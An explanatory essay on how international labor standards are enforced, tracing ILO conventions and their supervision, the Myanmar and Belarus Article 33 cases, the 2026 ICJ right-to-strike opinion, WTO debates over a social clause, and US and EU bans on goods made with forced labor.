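The 1919 constitution allowed trade penalties. A state could file a complaint if it thought another was breaking a convention both had ratified. A commission of inquiry could then recommend "measures of an economic character" against the offender, subject to review by the Permanent Court. If the offender failed to comply in time, Article 419 of the peace treaty let other members apply those measures. A large enough loss of trade would have worked like the fine in the four-firm example.

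But a state that had considered a convention and declined to ratify it faced no such penalty. It could reject a convention on hours and go on selling to the countries that accepted it, whereas the match convention had closed its members' markets to poisonous matches from outside. The penalties may even have given governments a reason not to ratify, since refusing was safer than ratifying and then failing to comply.

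The 1946 amendment removed the reference to economic measures. Under the new Article 33, the Governing Body, the ILO's executive, may recommend whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient" to secure compliance. The change took effect on 20 April 1948, according to an editor's note in the ILO's published constitution (ILO 2021).

### Would you limit hours if your rivals did?

The ILO's first convention, adopted in Washington in 1919, limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. A delegate from Czechoslovakia argued that it was needed to protect countries that had already passed such laws. However, the convention allowed a 60-hour week in British India and a 57-hour week in most Japanese industry. The US State Department's *Section II.—General principles (Art. 427)* shows that the peace treaty had already described "strict uniformity" as hard to achieve at once because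 of differences in climate, custom and industrial tradition. The exceptions covered some of the most important rivals of Lancashire mill owners, who competed with Indian and Japanese cloth.

Several governments ratified the convention only on condition that others did too. France's 1927 ratification would take effect once Germany and Britain had ratified. Neither ever did, so France was never bound. Austria, Italy and Latvia also attached conditions.

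A conditional promise removes the risk of going first. If France, Germany and Britain had each promised to ratify when the other two did, all three would have been bound at the same time, and none would have spent a year at a disadvantage. The obligations would also have been the same for each, as Thomas wanted. But one refusal was enough to release everyone. Something similar had happened with the match convention in 1906. After Japan indicated that it would not join, five other states declined to sign, and Britain insisted that it would sign only if all the others did.

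A government that expects Britain to stay out can also ratify on the condition that Britain ratifies too, which pleases its trade unions without giving anything up. France may therefore have ratified because it sincerely wanted a common rule, or because it wanted to appear to want one.

The hours people worked are better evidence. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, compiled them for full-time production workers outside farming in fourteen countries. The table shows the hours for seven of those countries, with each country's position on the convention.

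| Country | Weekly hours, 1913 | Weekly hours, 1929 | Position by the end of 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 59.5 | 48.2 | Ratified |
| France | 62.0 | 48.0 | Ratified with conditions |
| Italy | 62.4 | 48.8 | Ratified with conditions |
| Germany | 57.0 | 46.0 | Not ratified |
| Britain | 56.0 | 47.0 | Not ratified |
| Sweden | 56.0 | 48.0 | Not ratified |
| United States | 58.3 | 48.0 | Not an ILO member |

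Britain, Germany and the United States did not keep longer hours than Belgium, even though the convention bound only Belgium. This suggests that the convention was not the main reason countries shortened the working week. Although Britain stayed outside the treaty, its workers had a shorter week than those in Belgium or France. Hours fell most in France and Italy, but those countries started with the longest weeks, and their ratifications had not taken effect.

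Huberman and Minns estimated some of the 1913 figures from earlier trends, and some governments may have reported legal hours instead of actual ones. Still, these errors are unlikely to account for the whole change. The average week in the fourteen countries fell by 7.3 hours between 1870 and 1913, and then by another 9.2 hours over the next sixteen years.

Huberman and Minns attribute the later fall in working hours to political and social forces after the First World War. Domestic politics had mattered before the war too. After Belgium gave all men the vote in 1893, it passed a series of laws that shortened the working week. In the United States, steel companies gave up long hours in the 1920s, under political pressure and after the supply of immigrant workers had dried up. Workers had also demanded an eight-hour day long before the ILO existed, and stonemasons in Melbourne won one in 1856.

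The convention may still have helped by giving governments and unions a common target. By the mid-1920s, Belgium and Switzerland had loosened their commitment to the eight-hour standard, yet their average working weeks in 1929 were only slightly over 48 hours. Countries that never ratified the convention also ended up near that figure, so it is hard to attribute the result to the legal obligation.

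This result is compatible with a different form of the competition argument. Most of these countries shortened the week at about the same time, so few employers faced foreign rivals who still worked 60 hours. Strong labor movements in many countries may have produced much of the coordination that the treaty was supposed to provide. Such coordination lasts only while domestic politics in each country favor similar policies, and in the 1930s they diverged. By 1938 the average French week was down to 39 hours, partly because of new laws, while the British and German averages were above 48. By 1950 the French average had risen to 44.8 hours, but competition need not have been the cause, because a depression and a war had come in between.

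## Can the International Labour Organization make states keep their promises?

States must report regularly on how they apply the ILO conventions they ratify. If a state breaks its promise, the ILO can criticize it publicly, investigate it and, as a last resort, ask other countries to act against it. But the ILO cannot fine a state or block its exports, so compliance depends on whether the state minds the criticism and whether other governments are willing to act.

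Convention No. 87, adopted in 1948, gives workers and employers the right to form and join organizations of their own choosing. According to *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026), 158 states have ratified it. Suppose one of these states passes a law that lets officials dissolve any union they dislike. The table shows what the ILO can do about it.

| Step | Who acts | How long it takes | What the state stands to lose |
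|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic report | The government | Due every three years | Nothing yet |
| Experts' comments | Committee of Experts, 20 independent specialists | Published once a year | Reputation, through written criticism |
| Public session | Conference committee of governments, employers and workers | One session each June | Reputation, as its officials answer questions in public |
| Representation (Article 24) | A union or employers' organization | Often more than a year | Reputation, through a published finding |
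| Complaint (Article 26) | Another state that ratified the convention, a Conference delegate or the Governing Body | Sometimes years before the Governing Body decides | Bargaining power, under threat of an inquiry |
| Commission of inquiry | Usually three independent members | Under a year and a half in the cases below | Reputation, through a detailed report |
| Article 33 | The Governing Body proposes measures and the Conference votes | From 2 to 19 years after the inquiry reports | Whatever other states decide to withhold |

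The government writes the periodic report, so the experts rely on unions and employers' associations to tell them what it left out. This is a particular weakness for No. 87, because the unions that could report a breach may be the ones the government is shutting down. Still, a law that dissolves unions is public, so finding the breach is much easier than penalizing the government for it.

The experts publish an "observation" when they find a serious problem and send a "direct request" when they need information or have a technical question. The Conference committee has time for only about two dozen of the serious cases each June, so a government with a bad record may well escape questioning. A government that is questioned can promise a reform and face the same questions a year or two later.

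Unions usually take complaints about their rights to the Committee on Freedom of Association, whose 18 members come in equal numbers from governments, employers and workers. It also hears complaints against states that never ratified Convention No. 87, because every ILO member accepts the principle of freedom of association when it joins. A state therefore cannot avoid criticism altogether by not ratifying the convention.

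A formal complaint can produce results without an inquiry, because the Governing Body can hold off while the government negotiates. *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*, by Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker, describes a complaint that Qatar was violating the conventions on forced labor and labor inspection. The complaint was withdrawn after three years, when Qatar agreed to a three-year program of technical help from the ILO. In 2020, Qatar ended the rule that migrant workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs. The ILO was not the only source of pressure, since Qatar was also preparing to host the 2022 World Cup under close press scrutiny.

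### Three uses of Article 33

The Conference has acted under Article 33 three times, each time after a government failed to carry out an inquiry's recommendations.

| State and subject | Inquiry began | Inquiry reported | Article 33 resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, forced labor | 1997 | 1998 | 2000 |
| Belarus, union rights | 2003 | 2004 | 2023 |
| Myanmar, union rights and forced labor | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |

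The first inquiry found that Myanmar's army and officials had forced villagers to carry military supplies and build roads and railways. In 2000 the Conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure they were not helping it to use forced labor, but let each decide what that required. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003, but the immediate cause was an attack on the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi's convoy. In 1997, before the inquiry reported, the European Union had withdrawn Myanmar's tariff preferences because of forced labor.

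Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002, and in 2007 it agreed to a procedure through which victims of forced labor could complain. The Conference lifted its restrictions in 2012 and 2013, after the military had begun political reforms and the country had replaced the colonial-era laws that allowed forced labor. The ILO probably contributed to these changes, since the complaints procedure was its own work. But its effect is hard to separate from those of Western sanctions and the wider political opening, which happened over the same years.

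The Conference adopted its resolution on Belarus under Article 33 in 2023, nineteen years after the inquiry's report. The European Union had already withdrawn Belarus's tariff preferences in 2007, citing violations of union rights. By the time the Conference acted, the Belarusian authorities had dissolved the independent unions that the inquiry was meant to protect.

The resolution has not brought them back. Bart (2026) reports in *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo* that nothing fundamental has changed inside Belarus and that some union activists are still in prison. In October 2026, more than three years after the Belarus resolution, exiled unionists from Belarus and Myanmar met Norwegian government, union and employer representatives in Oslo to discuss how to put ILO decisions into practice.

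Myanmar's military seized power again in February 2021. APHEDA's *Jet Fuel Supply to the Myanmar Military Junta* (2025) reports that more than 4,000 civilians have been killed and over 20,000 people detained since then. On 5 June 2025 the Conference adopted a second Article 33 resolution on Myanmar, this time by consensus, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025). The resolution called on members to "disable" the military's ability to commit atrocity crimes, as quoted in Fortify Rights' *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025).

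Two days later, Myanmar's Labour Ministry dismissed the resolution as politically motivated and predicted that it would not affect employers, workers or businesses (Bernama, *Myanmar junta rejects UN labour resolution as politically driven*, 2025). So far the ministry has been largely right. The European Union's March statement, *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026), describes a worsening situation and "continued and deliberate non-compliance" by the military. The military released three prominent unionists and labor activists in October 2025, one of them as the inquiry had requested. In February 2026 it released nine more activists, but it had arrested those nine only the year before.

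Other governments have done little that can be traced to the resolution. Campaigners want them to cut off the jet fuel the military uses for air strikes, but only Canada has banned its supply, according to a statement in Mizzima's *JFM calls on western governments to target jet fuel supply chain*. Canada announced the ban in January 2023, more than two years before the resolution. A year after the resolution, the global union federation IndustriALL was still asking for more sanctions and an end to Myanmar's trade preferences, according to Singsit's *IndustriALL demands ILO cut funding to Myanmar junta over labour abuse* (2026).

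Their reluctance illustrates the problem the ILO was founded to solve, since a government that cuts off trade may lose the business to countries that keep trading. The ILO is preparing a system for confidentially documenting violations in Myanmar, which could help companies decide whether to buy there. Better evidence will make the abuses harder to deny, but it will not compensate governments for the trade they give up.

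### When employers stopped the public sessions

The ILO can criticize a state for breaking a convention only if its members broadly agree on what the convention requires. Convention No. 87 does not mention strikes. The Committee of Experts suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might breach it, and by 1992 had concluded that the right of unions to organize their activities includes the right to strike. From 1989, employers' delegates challenged this reading and the experts' authority to make it. They argued that only the International Court of Justice could give an authoritative interpretation.

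In 2012, the employers' delegates refused to discuss any case that concerned Convention No. 87 or the right to strike. They and the workers' delegates could not agree on a list of cases, so the Conference committee examined none that year. Governments accused of breaking conventions on other subjects also escaped public questioning. The committee later resumed its work, but it has left the right to strike out of its conclusions ever since.

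This did not require any state to withdraw from the convention or anyone to amend it. Employers have seats in the ILO because a labor standard is easier to apply if they have helped to write it, but those seats also let them interrupt enforcement of a rule they thought the experts had invented.

In July 2023 the workers' group asked for the dispute to go to the Court, but the employers wanted to keep negotiating. Their international federation, the IOE, acknowledged a right to strike in *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* but argued that governments, employers and unions should settle its scope and limits among themselves. The Governing Body sent the dispute to the Court that November. It left out an additional question from an earlier draft about whether the experts had the authority to derive a right to strike from the convention.

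On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice concluded by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The Court began with the text of the convention, where Article 3 lets workers' organizations organize their "activities" and Article 10 defines these organizations by their purpose of "furthering and defending" workers' interests. It reasoned that a strike is an activity with that purpose, and that nothing in the convention excludes strikes.

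A large majority of the states bound by the convention agreed with this reading, but several had objected over the years, so the Court could not treat the matter as settled by common practice. It relied instead on two United Nations human rights covenants from 1966. One explicitly protects the right to strike, and the committee that oversees the other has long read such a right into it. Only four of the states bound by No. 87 belong to neither covenant, and the Court found no sign that any of the four rejected the right.

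The employers had relied heavily on the drafting history, in which some governments said the convention should not deal with strikes. The Court found that history inconclusive because most of the discussion had been about strikes by public officials. It gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, though it did not consider itself bound by them.

UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* summarizes two of the dissents. Judge Peter Tomka thought the convention protected the formation and internal running of organizations, but not particular forms of economic action. Judge Xue Hanqin called the majority's approach "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Some who welcomed the outcome also doubted the Court's reasoning. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, criticizes its treatment of state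 consent.

The objection about consent matters for any international rule that depends on ratification, because a government that expects others to read new duties into a treaty decades later has a reason not to ratify it. But if each government could decide what a vague word like "activities" covers, a government could ban strikes without admitting to a breach. In this case the experts had stated their view clearly by 1992, and any state that disagreed could have withdrawn from the convention.

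The opinion is not binding and leaves the content and limits of the right open, so governments can still argue about whether they may forbid strikes by civil servants or strikes in support of other workers. Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, thinks the opinion's main effect was to prevent damage, since the opposite answer could have unsettled the case law of other courts that rely on ILO materials. Bogg also notes the irony that the employers' own "strike" in 2012 led to this recognition of the right.

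The International Trade Union Confederation welcomed the opinion and expects the ILO to resume full supervision of Convention No. 87, including on strikes (ITUC 2026). Its general secretary, Luc Triangle, says in CIVICUS's *International institutions can give meaningful answers to questions affecting millions of people* that unions will keep using the opinion in national, regional and international advocacy. The ILO's Governing Body was due to consider its response in November 2026. Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* calls it uncertain whether the employers will accept the opinion. Because the opinion does not address the limits of the right, they can accept it and still oppose most of what the experts have written about strikes.

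### Do states ratify what they already do?

If states that ratify a convention treat workers better than states that do not, the convention may not be the reason. Governments that already meet a standard can ratify it easily, while those that would have to change their laws may choose not to. India has ratified neither Convention No. 87 nor its companion on collective bargaining, partly because Indian law restricts strikes by public employees, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

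One way to reduce this problem is to compare the change in conditions in countries that ratify with the change over the same years in countries that do not. Suppose the average working week falls by five hours over ten years in countries that ratify a convention on hours, and by four hours in countries that do not. The estimated effect of the convention is the difference, a reduction of one hour a week.

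The comparison understates the convention's influence if the convention also encouraged some countries to shorten hours without ratifying it. It may overstate that influence if a reforming government takes office, ratifies a convention and hires more inspectors, because the government might have improved conditions anyway. To correct for this second error, a researcher needs something that made some states ratify but had no other effect on their workers, which is hard to find.

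Widespread ratification of Convention No. 87 clearly has not brought widespread compliance. The International Trade Union Confederation, cited by Wolters Kluwer, counted 131 countries that restricted or banned strikes in 2025, 87% of those surveyed. Only 29 ILO members have not ratified the convention, so about 100 of the 131 must have ratified it. The count comes from a union body and combines partial restrictions with outright bans. It also cannot show how many more countries would restrict strikes without the convention.

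Ratification still matters, despite these figures. If it had no consequences, India could have ratified No. 87 for the praise and kept its laws. Some governments also change their laws when the experts criticize them. In 2022, the Committee of Experts asked Kiribati to amend its legislation on strikes, and Kiribati replied that it had done so, although nobody had threatened its trade. The experts' comments can prompt reform elsewhere too, particularly where a government has no strong objection but has not got around to it, or lacks the lawyers and inspectors to carry it out.

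Belarus and Myanmar had much more to lose by complying. Independent unions can organize opposition to an authoritarian government, so its leaders may see them as a threat to their hold on power. Public criticism does them little harm by comparison. Most governments that hold back because of foreign competition have more to lose than Kiribati but less than Belarus, since complying would reduce their trade without driving them from power. Their decision depends on whether criticism would harm them more than losing that trade, which will vary with the industry and with how much their voters and customers care.

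The ILO now relies less on binding promises. Jakovleski and colleagues count nine new conventions and protocols between 1998 and the late 2010s, compared with 17 recommendations, which states do not ratify. The 2011 convention on domestic workers had only 25 ratifications when they wrote. A recommendation can reach governments that would refuse a treaty, but a government that ignores it breaks no promise. States that want a stronger penalty have to look outside the ILO, for example by attaching labor conditions to trade.

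## May a country refuse goods because of how they were made?

A government that ignores the ILO risks criticism, but the World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, can enforce its rules through trade. It hears disputes between its members and can let the winner raise tariffs on the loser's goods until the loser complies. In the 1990s, unions and some rich countries wanted to use that power to enforce labor rights, so they proposed a social clause, which would make access to trade depend on respect for basic labor standards.

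The Havana Charter of 1948, a plan for an international trade organization, would have committed members to act against unfair labor conditions, particularly in production for export. The United States never ratified it, and the organization never came into being. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 governed world trade instead. Its only rule about working conditions is an exception that lets countries restrict trade in goods made by prisoners.

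The United States and France pressed for a social clause in 1994, when ministers met in Marrakesh to sign the agreement creating the WTO. They relied on the argument in the ILO's preamble and wanted to add a trade penalty. A country that jails union organizers can hold wages down and undersell a country that lets workers organize. If it risked losing its export markets, it might no longer gain from repression. A social clause would also have reached states that refuse to ratify ILO conventions, since few countries can do without WTO membership.

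Many developing countries saw a threat to their main advantage in trade, cheap labor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *WTO's Small Step Forward on Workers' Rights*, they feared that rich countries' concern for their workers was a disguised attempt to keep out their goods. The fear was reasonable, because a South Carolina textile manufacturer losing orders to Bangladesh gains from any barrier against Bangladeshi cloth, whatever the official reason for it. The penalties would also have been unequal, because losing American customers would devastate Bangladesh's clothing industry, while losing Bangladeshi customers would barely affect the United States.

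### What ministers agreed in Singapore

The WTO's ministers held their first conference in Singapore in December 1996. A draft declaration circulating that November largely followed the American position on labor, according to the trade news service SUNS (1996). Some developing countries wanted the declaration not to mention labor, while others thought a carefully worded paragraph would settle the matter for good. Global Policy Forum reports that the second group prevailed.

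In the WTO's *Singapore Ministerial Declaration* (1996), ministers renewed their commitment to "internationally recognized core labour standards" and named the ILO as the body to deal with them. They also rejected using labor standards for protectionist purposes and agreed that the comparative advantage of low-wage countries "must in no way be put into question". They did not list the core standards, which the WTO elsewhere identifies as freedom of association and bans on forced labor, child labor and discrimination at work.

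The declaration contains no procedure or penalty for breaches. Ministers created working groups on investment, competition policy and government procurement, but none on labor. The conference chairman, Yeo Cheow Tong of Singapore, assured worried delegations that the text would not let the WTO acquire authority over labor standards, as SUNS reported that day. But Khor's *After Singapore, the battle of interpretations begin* reports that delegations were already disagreeing at their press conferences about what they had accepted.

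The United States tried again at the 1999 Seattle conference, asking for a working group on trade and labor. Tens of thousands of people, including union members and environmentalists, protested outside. During the conference, President Bill Clinton told a newspaper that he wanted trade agreements to eventually enforce labor standards with sanctions. Many delegates from developing countries concluded that the working group was a first step toward the penalties they had resisted in Singapore.

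The Seattle conference ended without a declaration. Labor was only one cause. Governments were also far apart on farm subsidies, and many poorer countries resented the small private meetings where the larger powers negotiated. In the WTO's Doha declaration of 2001, ministers only reaffirmed the Singapore text. Supporters of labor conditions then focused more on smaller trade agreements.

### Does trade competition lower labor standards?

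The case for a social clause is stronger if competition for trade lowers labor standards. Global compliance with labor rights fell between 2015 and 2023 while trade grew (Miravet and Martinez, 2026), but trade may not have caused the fall. A better test is whether a country's standards fall after its competitors' standards fall.

Several studies found signs of such a race to the bottom. *A race to the bottom in labor standards* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) covered 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The link was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak. Olney (2013) found that countries attracted more foreign investment when they loosened job protection, and that they undercut one another's rules.

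Davies and Vadlamannati found the effect more in practice than in written law, as did Wang (2018) in *Economic Competition, Policy Interdependence, and Labour Rights*. Wang's explanation is that repealing a labor law damages a government's reputation, so a government that wants to help its exporters can leave the law in place and stop enforcing it.

*Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, 2022) argued that such results could be misleading. The earlier studies did not separate improvements in standards from declines. If Vietnam strengthened its unions and Cambodia followed, the two countries' standards would move together, just as they would in a race to the bottom. Wang had also compared exports in ten broad categories, one of which covers both cork products and steel, so countries selling quite different goods could count as close competitors.

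Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi compared exports in narrower categories and gave more weight to competitors that sold more, because a change in China's labor practices should worry Cambodia more than a change in Cambodia's worries China. They then took only the cases where competitors' respect for union rights had worsened overall from one year to the next, and asked whether a country's own record worsened the following year.

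A race to the bottom would produce a clearly positive estimate. In data on 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, the estimate was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025. In different data on 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, it was −0.025, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Because competitors influence each other, the study used the politics of competitor countries to predict their practices, and another method gave similar results. Only one of the many variations gave weak support for a race to the bottom, and it used the broad product categories that the study had criticized.

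Competition might also stop standards from rising, even if it doesn't push them down. This is closer to the problem of the mill owner who would like a shorter working day. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested this by asking whether countries improved their practices after their competitors did, and found no sign of it.

These results seriously weaken the general claim that export competition erodes union rights, but narrower claims could still be true. Olney's study and that of Davies and Vadlamannati concern competition for investment, which Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi did not test in the same way. Their data also exclude wages, working hours and safety, where competition might lead a government or factory to lower standards without restricting union rights. National figures can also hide pressure on a single industry, such as the textile mills whose long hours before 1913 gave them an advantage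 abroad.

The economic model in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* suggests how both sets of findings could be partly right. In the model, trade makes countries richer, and richer countries choose stricter standards. But when a country similar to an existing exporter joins the world market, the exporter has a reason to relax its standards. This pressure would fall mainly on poor countries competing with similar countries, where Davies and Vadlamannati found the strongest effect.

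Low labor standards may bring the exporting country little benefit. *Labour Rights Violations, Exports and Income Per Capita* (Carrere, Olarreaga and Reverdy, 2026) found that low- and middle-income countries that specialize in sectors with many labor rights violations tend to end up with lower income per person, because productivity in those sectors is lower. A government may still protect such a sector if its owners are powerful.

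### What the GATT requires

Without a social clause, a country that wants to refuse goods on labor grounds has to justify the refusal under general trade law. Suppose it bans shirts sewn by forced workers and an exporting country complains to the WTO. The ban could breach three GATT duties. Article I requires a country to give every WTO member's goods the best treatment it gives to "like" goods from anywhere. Article III requires it to treat imported goods no worse than like goods made at home. Article XI generally forbids import bans.

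A shirt sewn by a prisoner in a labor camp looks and wears the same as one sewn by a free worker. WTO judges decide whether goods are alike mainly by comparing their physical properties, uses, tariff classification and what consumers think of them. Consumers who care about forced labor might regard the two shirts as different products, but a government could not count on judges to agree. A ban on these shirts is a process-based import restriction, which limits imports based on how they were made rather than what they are. The 1906 ban on white phosphorus matches avoided this difficulty because the matches themselves contained the poison, which made them physically different from other matches.

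A measure that breaches these duties can still be lawful under Article XX, which lists general exceptions. A country may take measures necessary to protect public morals, or to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It may also restrict the products of prison labor, and act to conserve natural resources if it restricts its own producers too. Under the article's opening words, which lawyers call the chapeau, a country relying on any exception must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade.

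### Tuna, shrimp and seals

The law on such restrictions developed through disputes about animals. In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing boats drowned many dolphins by surrounding them with nets to catch the tuna. The United States banned tuna from Mexico because Mexican boats killed too many dolphins. To sell tuna there, Mexico had to keep its fleet's dolphin kill rate within 1.25 times the American fleet's rate over the same period, so it could not know the limit until the season was over.

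In 1991 a GATT panel ruled against the US ban on Mexican tuna. It reasoned that how the tuna was caught did not affect it as a product, and that Article XX did not let a country protect animals outside its own territory. Otherwise, it said, any country could shut out goods from another whose conservation laws it disliked. A second panel in 1994 dropped the territorial limit but held that a country could not use trade measures to force others to change their policies. GATT members adopted neither report. Under this reasoning, a ban on goods made under poor labor conditions would have had little chance, because such bans are usually meant to change conditions in foreign workplaces.

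The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, took a different approach in the Shrimp–Turtle case of 1998. The United States required shrimp boats to fit their nets with devices that let sea turtles escape, and it barred shrimp from countries without a similar requirement. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body held that a measure could qualify for an exception even if it made market access depend on the exporting country's policies. It also found that the turtles had a sufficient link to the United States because they migrated through American waters.

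The United States still lost in 1998, because of how it had applied the ban. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four Asian countries. It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the Asian countries four months. American officials also insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same program as the United States, and they rejected shrimp caught with the right devices if the boat came from an uncertified country.

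The United States kept the ban but changed how it was administered. It accepted foreign programs that were comparable in effectiveness to its own and tried in good faith to negotiate an agreement with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the revised measure, and the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001, although the negotiations had not produced a treaty. The United States had to negotiate seriously, but a country could not defeat the ban by refusing to sign an agreement.

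EC–Seal Products (2014) is a closer precedent for labor standards. The European Union had banned most seal products because many Europeans considered the hunts cruel, and Canada and Norway complained. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. But the ban's exemption for products of traditional Inuit hunts in practice favored Greenland's Inuit over Canada's. The ban therefore failed the opening condition of Article XX, and the EU rewrote the exemption.

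### What would a labor ban have to show?

The Appellate Body never ruled on a ban based on labor conditions. After the seals case, a government defending such a ban would probably rely on public morals. It could argue that its citizens find forced labor abhorrent and do not want to support it by buying the goods. That argument is easier to make about forced labor than about long hours or low pay, because nearly every country has formally condemned forced labor. A ban on shirts from factories with a 60-hour week would look much more like an attack on low-wage competition.

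The government would then have to show that the ban was necessary. Judges would weigh the importance of the ban's purpose, how much the ban contributed to it and how far it restricted trade, and would ask whether a milder measure, such as labeling, could achieve as much. If the purpose is to keep citizens from profiting from forced labor, a ban may contribute even when the exporter sells the same shirts elsewhere. Those sales would make it harder for a government to show that its ban helps free the workers, if that is its stated purpose. In the seals case, the Appellate Body also left open whether the morals exception has any territorial limit.

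The opening condition of Article XX would probably cause the most trouble. The Shrimp–Turtle rulings imply that a factory should be able to prove its own goods were made without abuses, even if its government tolerates abuses elsewhere. The importing country would also have to treat its own products consistently. American law bans imports made by convict labor, but its restriction on interstate sales of prison-made goods exempts farm products. A foreign exporter of prison-grown vegetables could fairly ask why the moral objection applies to its vegetables but not to American ones.

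The prison-labor exception is attractive because it does not require a measure to be "necessary". It clearly covers goods from a prison factory, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers goods made with other forced labor, such as work by migrants whose employer has taken their passports.

### Bans on goods made with forced labor

Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 bars imports of goods made wholly or partly with convict, forced or indentured labor. Until Congress removed the exemption in 2016, the law exempted goods that the United States did not produce enough of to meet demand. It could therefore protect American manufacturers from competition with foreign forced labor, but it did not keep out goods when there was no domestic industry to protect.

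US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) enforces the ban through withhold release orders. When evidence reasonably indicates that a producer uses forced labor, CBP can detain that producer's goods at every port unless the importer proves they were made without forced labor. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) describes three orders issued in June 2026, one against copper from a Chinese-owned company in Serbia and two against clothing makers in Jordan. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counts two orders in 2024, five in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026.

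CBP also has to explain its evidence. In September 2025 the US Court of International Trade threw out a forced-labor finding against Kingtom Aluminio, an aluminum producer in the Dominican Republic, because the agency had published only its conclusions, according to Mondaq's *CIT Vacates CBP Forced Labor Finding Against Aluminum Importer*. Like the inspectors, CBP has to prove what happened inside a workplace, which is harder when the workplace is in another country.

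The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, largely avoids that problem. Authorities in Xinjiang, a region of western China, have detained Uyghurs and other minorities and placed many in state work programs. Under the act, CBP presumes that anything made in Xinjiang, or by a firm on a public list, involved forced labor. An importer can get a shipment released by tracing its materials to show that none came from Xinjiang or a listed firm. Otherwise it must give clear and convincing evidence that no forced labor was involved, which is almost impossible where independent investigators cannot work freely.

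The presumption that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labor lets U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) check where goods came from instead of whether workers were coerced, which is harder to establish. Chemical tests can sometimes show where cotton grew but not whether its pickers were free to leave. Materials are still hard to trace through several countries, however. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* notes that CBP may stop goods finished in a second country if any of their materials came from Xinjiang.

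The European Union has chosen a different design for its forced labor regulation, which will apply from December 2027.

| | Section 307 | Uyghur Act | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | 1930 | June 2022 | December 2027 |
| Goods covered | Imports from producers linked to forced labor | Imports with materials from Xinjiang or a listed firm | Any product sold in the EU or exported from it |
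| Who has to prove the case | CBP needs reasonable evidence, then the importer must answer it | The importer | The authorities |
| Covers goods made at home | No | No | Yes |

The EU's rule should be easier to defend at the WTO because it treats European and foreign goods alike and singles out no country. It also covers exports, so a European factory could not do as Swedish match makers did and keep a banned product for foreign customers. But European authorities will have to prove forced labor themselves, and a government that runs the labor program is unlikely to let them in. If a company or government refuses to cooperate, the authorities may draw conclusions from the available facts, and the rule's effect will depend largely on how willing they are to do so.

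### How many shipments were stopped?

By December 2023, CBP had stopped 6,315 shipments under the Uyghur Act. CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023) shows that it had denied entry to 2,547 of them and released 2,724, with the rest undecided. CBP released slightly more than half of the shipments it decided on, generally because importers could show that the goods fell outside the law.

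Later totals make enforcement look steadier than it was. *In Just Two Years, Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force* (2024), an official fact sheet from July of that year, reports more than 9,000 shipments worth over $3.4 billion. By January 2026 the total had passed 18,000, but their value had risen only to $3.81 billion, according to *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026). The first 9,000 shipments averaged about $380,000 each and the next 9,000 only about $45,000, because CBP was stopping many more small cargoes, or parts of cargoes, for each large one.

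Enforcement also varied sharply from month to month. CBP stopped roughly 7,325 shipments in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026). But The American Prospect (2025) reported that stops between March and July 2025 were 40% lower than a year earlier. In July CBP stopped only 14 shipments, a low that CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* calls unprecedented. Importers deciding whether to pay for careful tracing have to guess how likely a stop will be next year, and so few stops in July would have given them little reason to spend more.

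A fall in stops could also mean that importers have cleaned up their supply chains. But *Over-Exposed*, a 2023 study by Alan Crawford and Laura Murphy of Sheffield Hallam University, found that several large solar manufacturers had set up separate supply chains without Xinjiang materials for the United States, while still using those materials in panels for other markets. American law also lets importers send detained goods out of the country, and a buyer elsewhere may not ask how they were made.

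This rerouting is a form of leakage. One country's ban can keep the goods out of its own shops while the same people continue to work in the same factories. If Europe enforces a ban too, the producers will lose another large market. As with poisonous matches, each country that closes its market makes the practice less profitable, though China could still use the materials at home.

### Tariffs on sixty economies

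In July 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced tariffs on 60 economies because it had found that 54 of them had no effective ban on imports made with forced labor and six did not enforce their bans (USTR 2026). These economies supply 99.4% of American imports, according to the USTR fact sheet. USTR argued that the failures put honest companies at a disadvantage and helped exporters get around existing restrictions.

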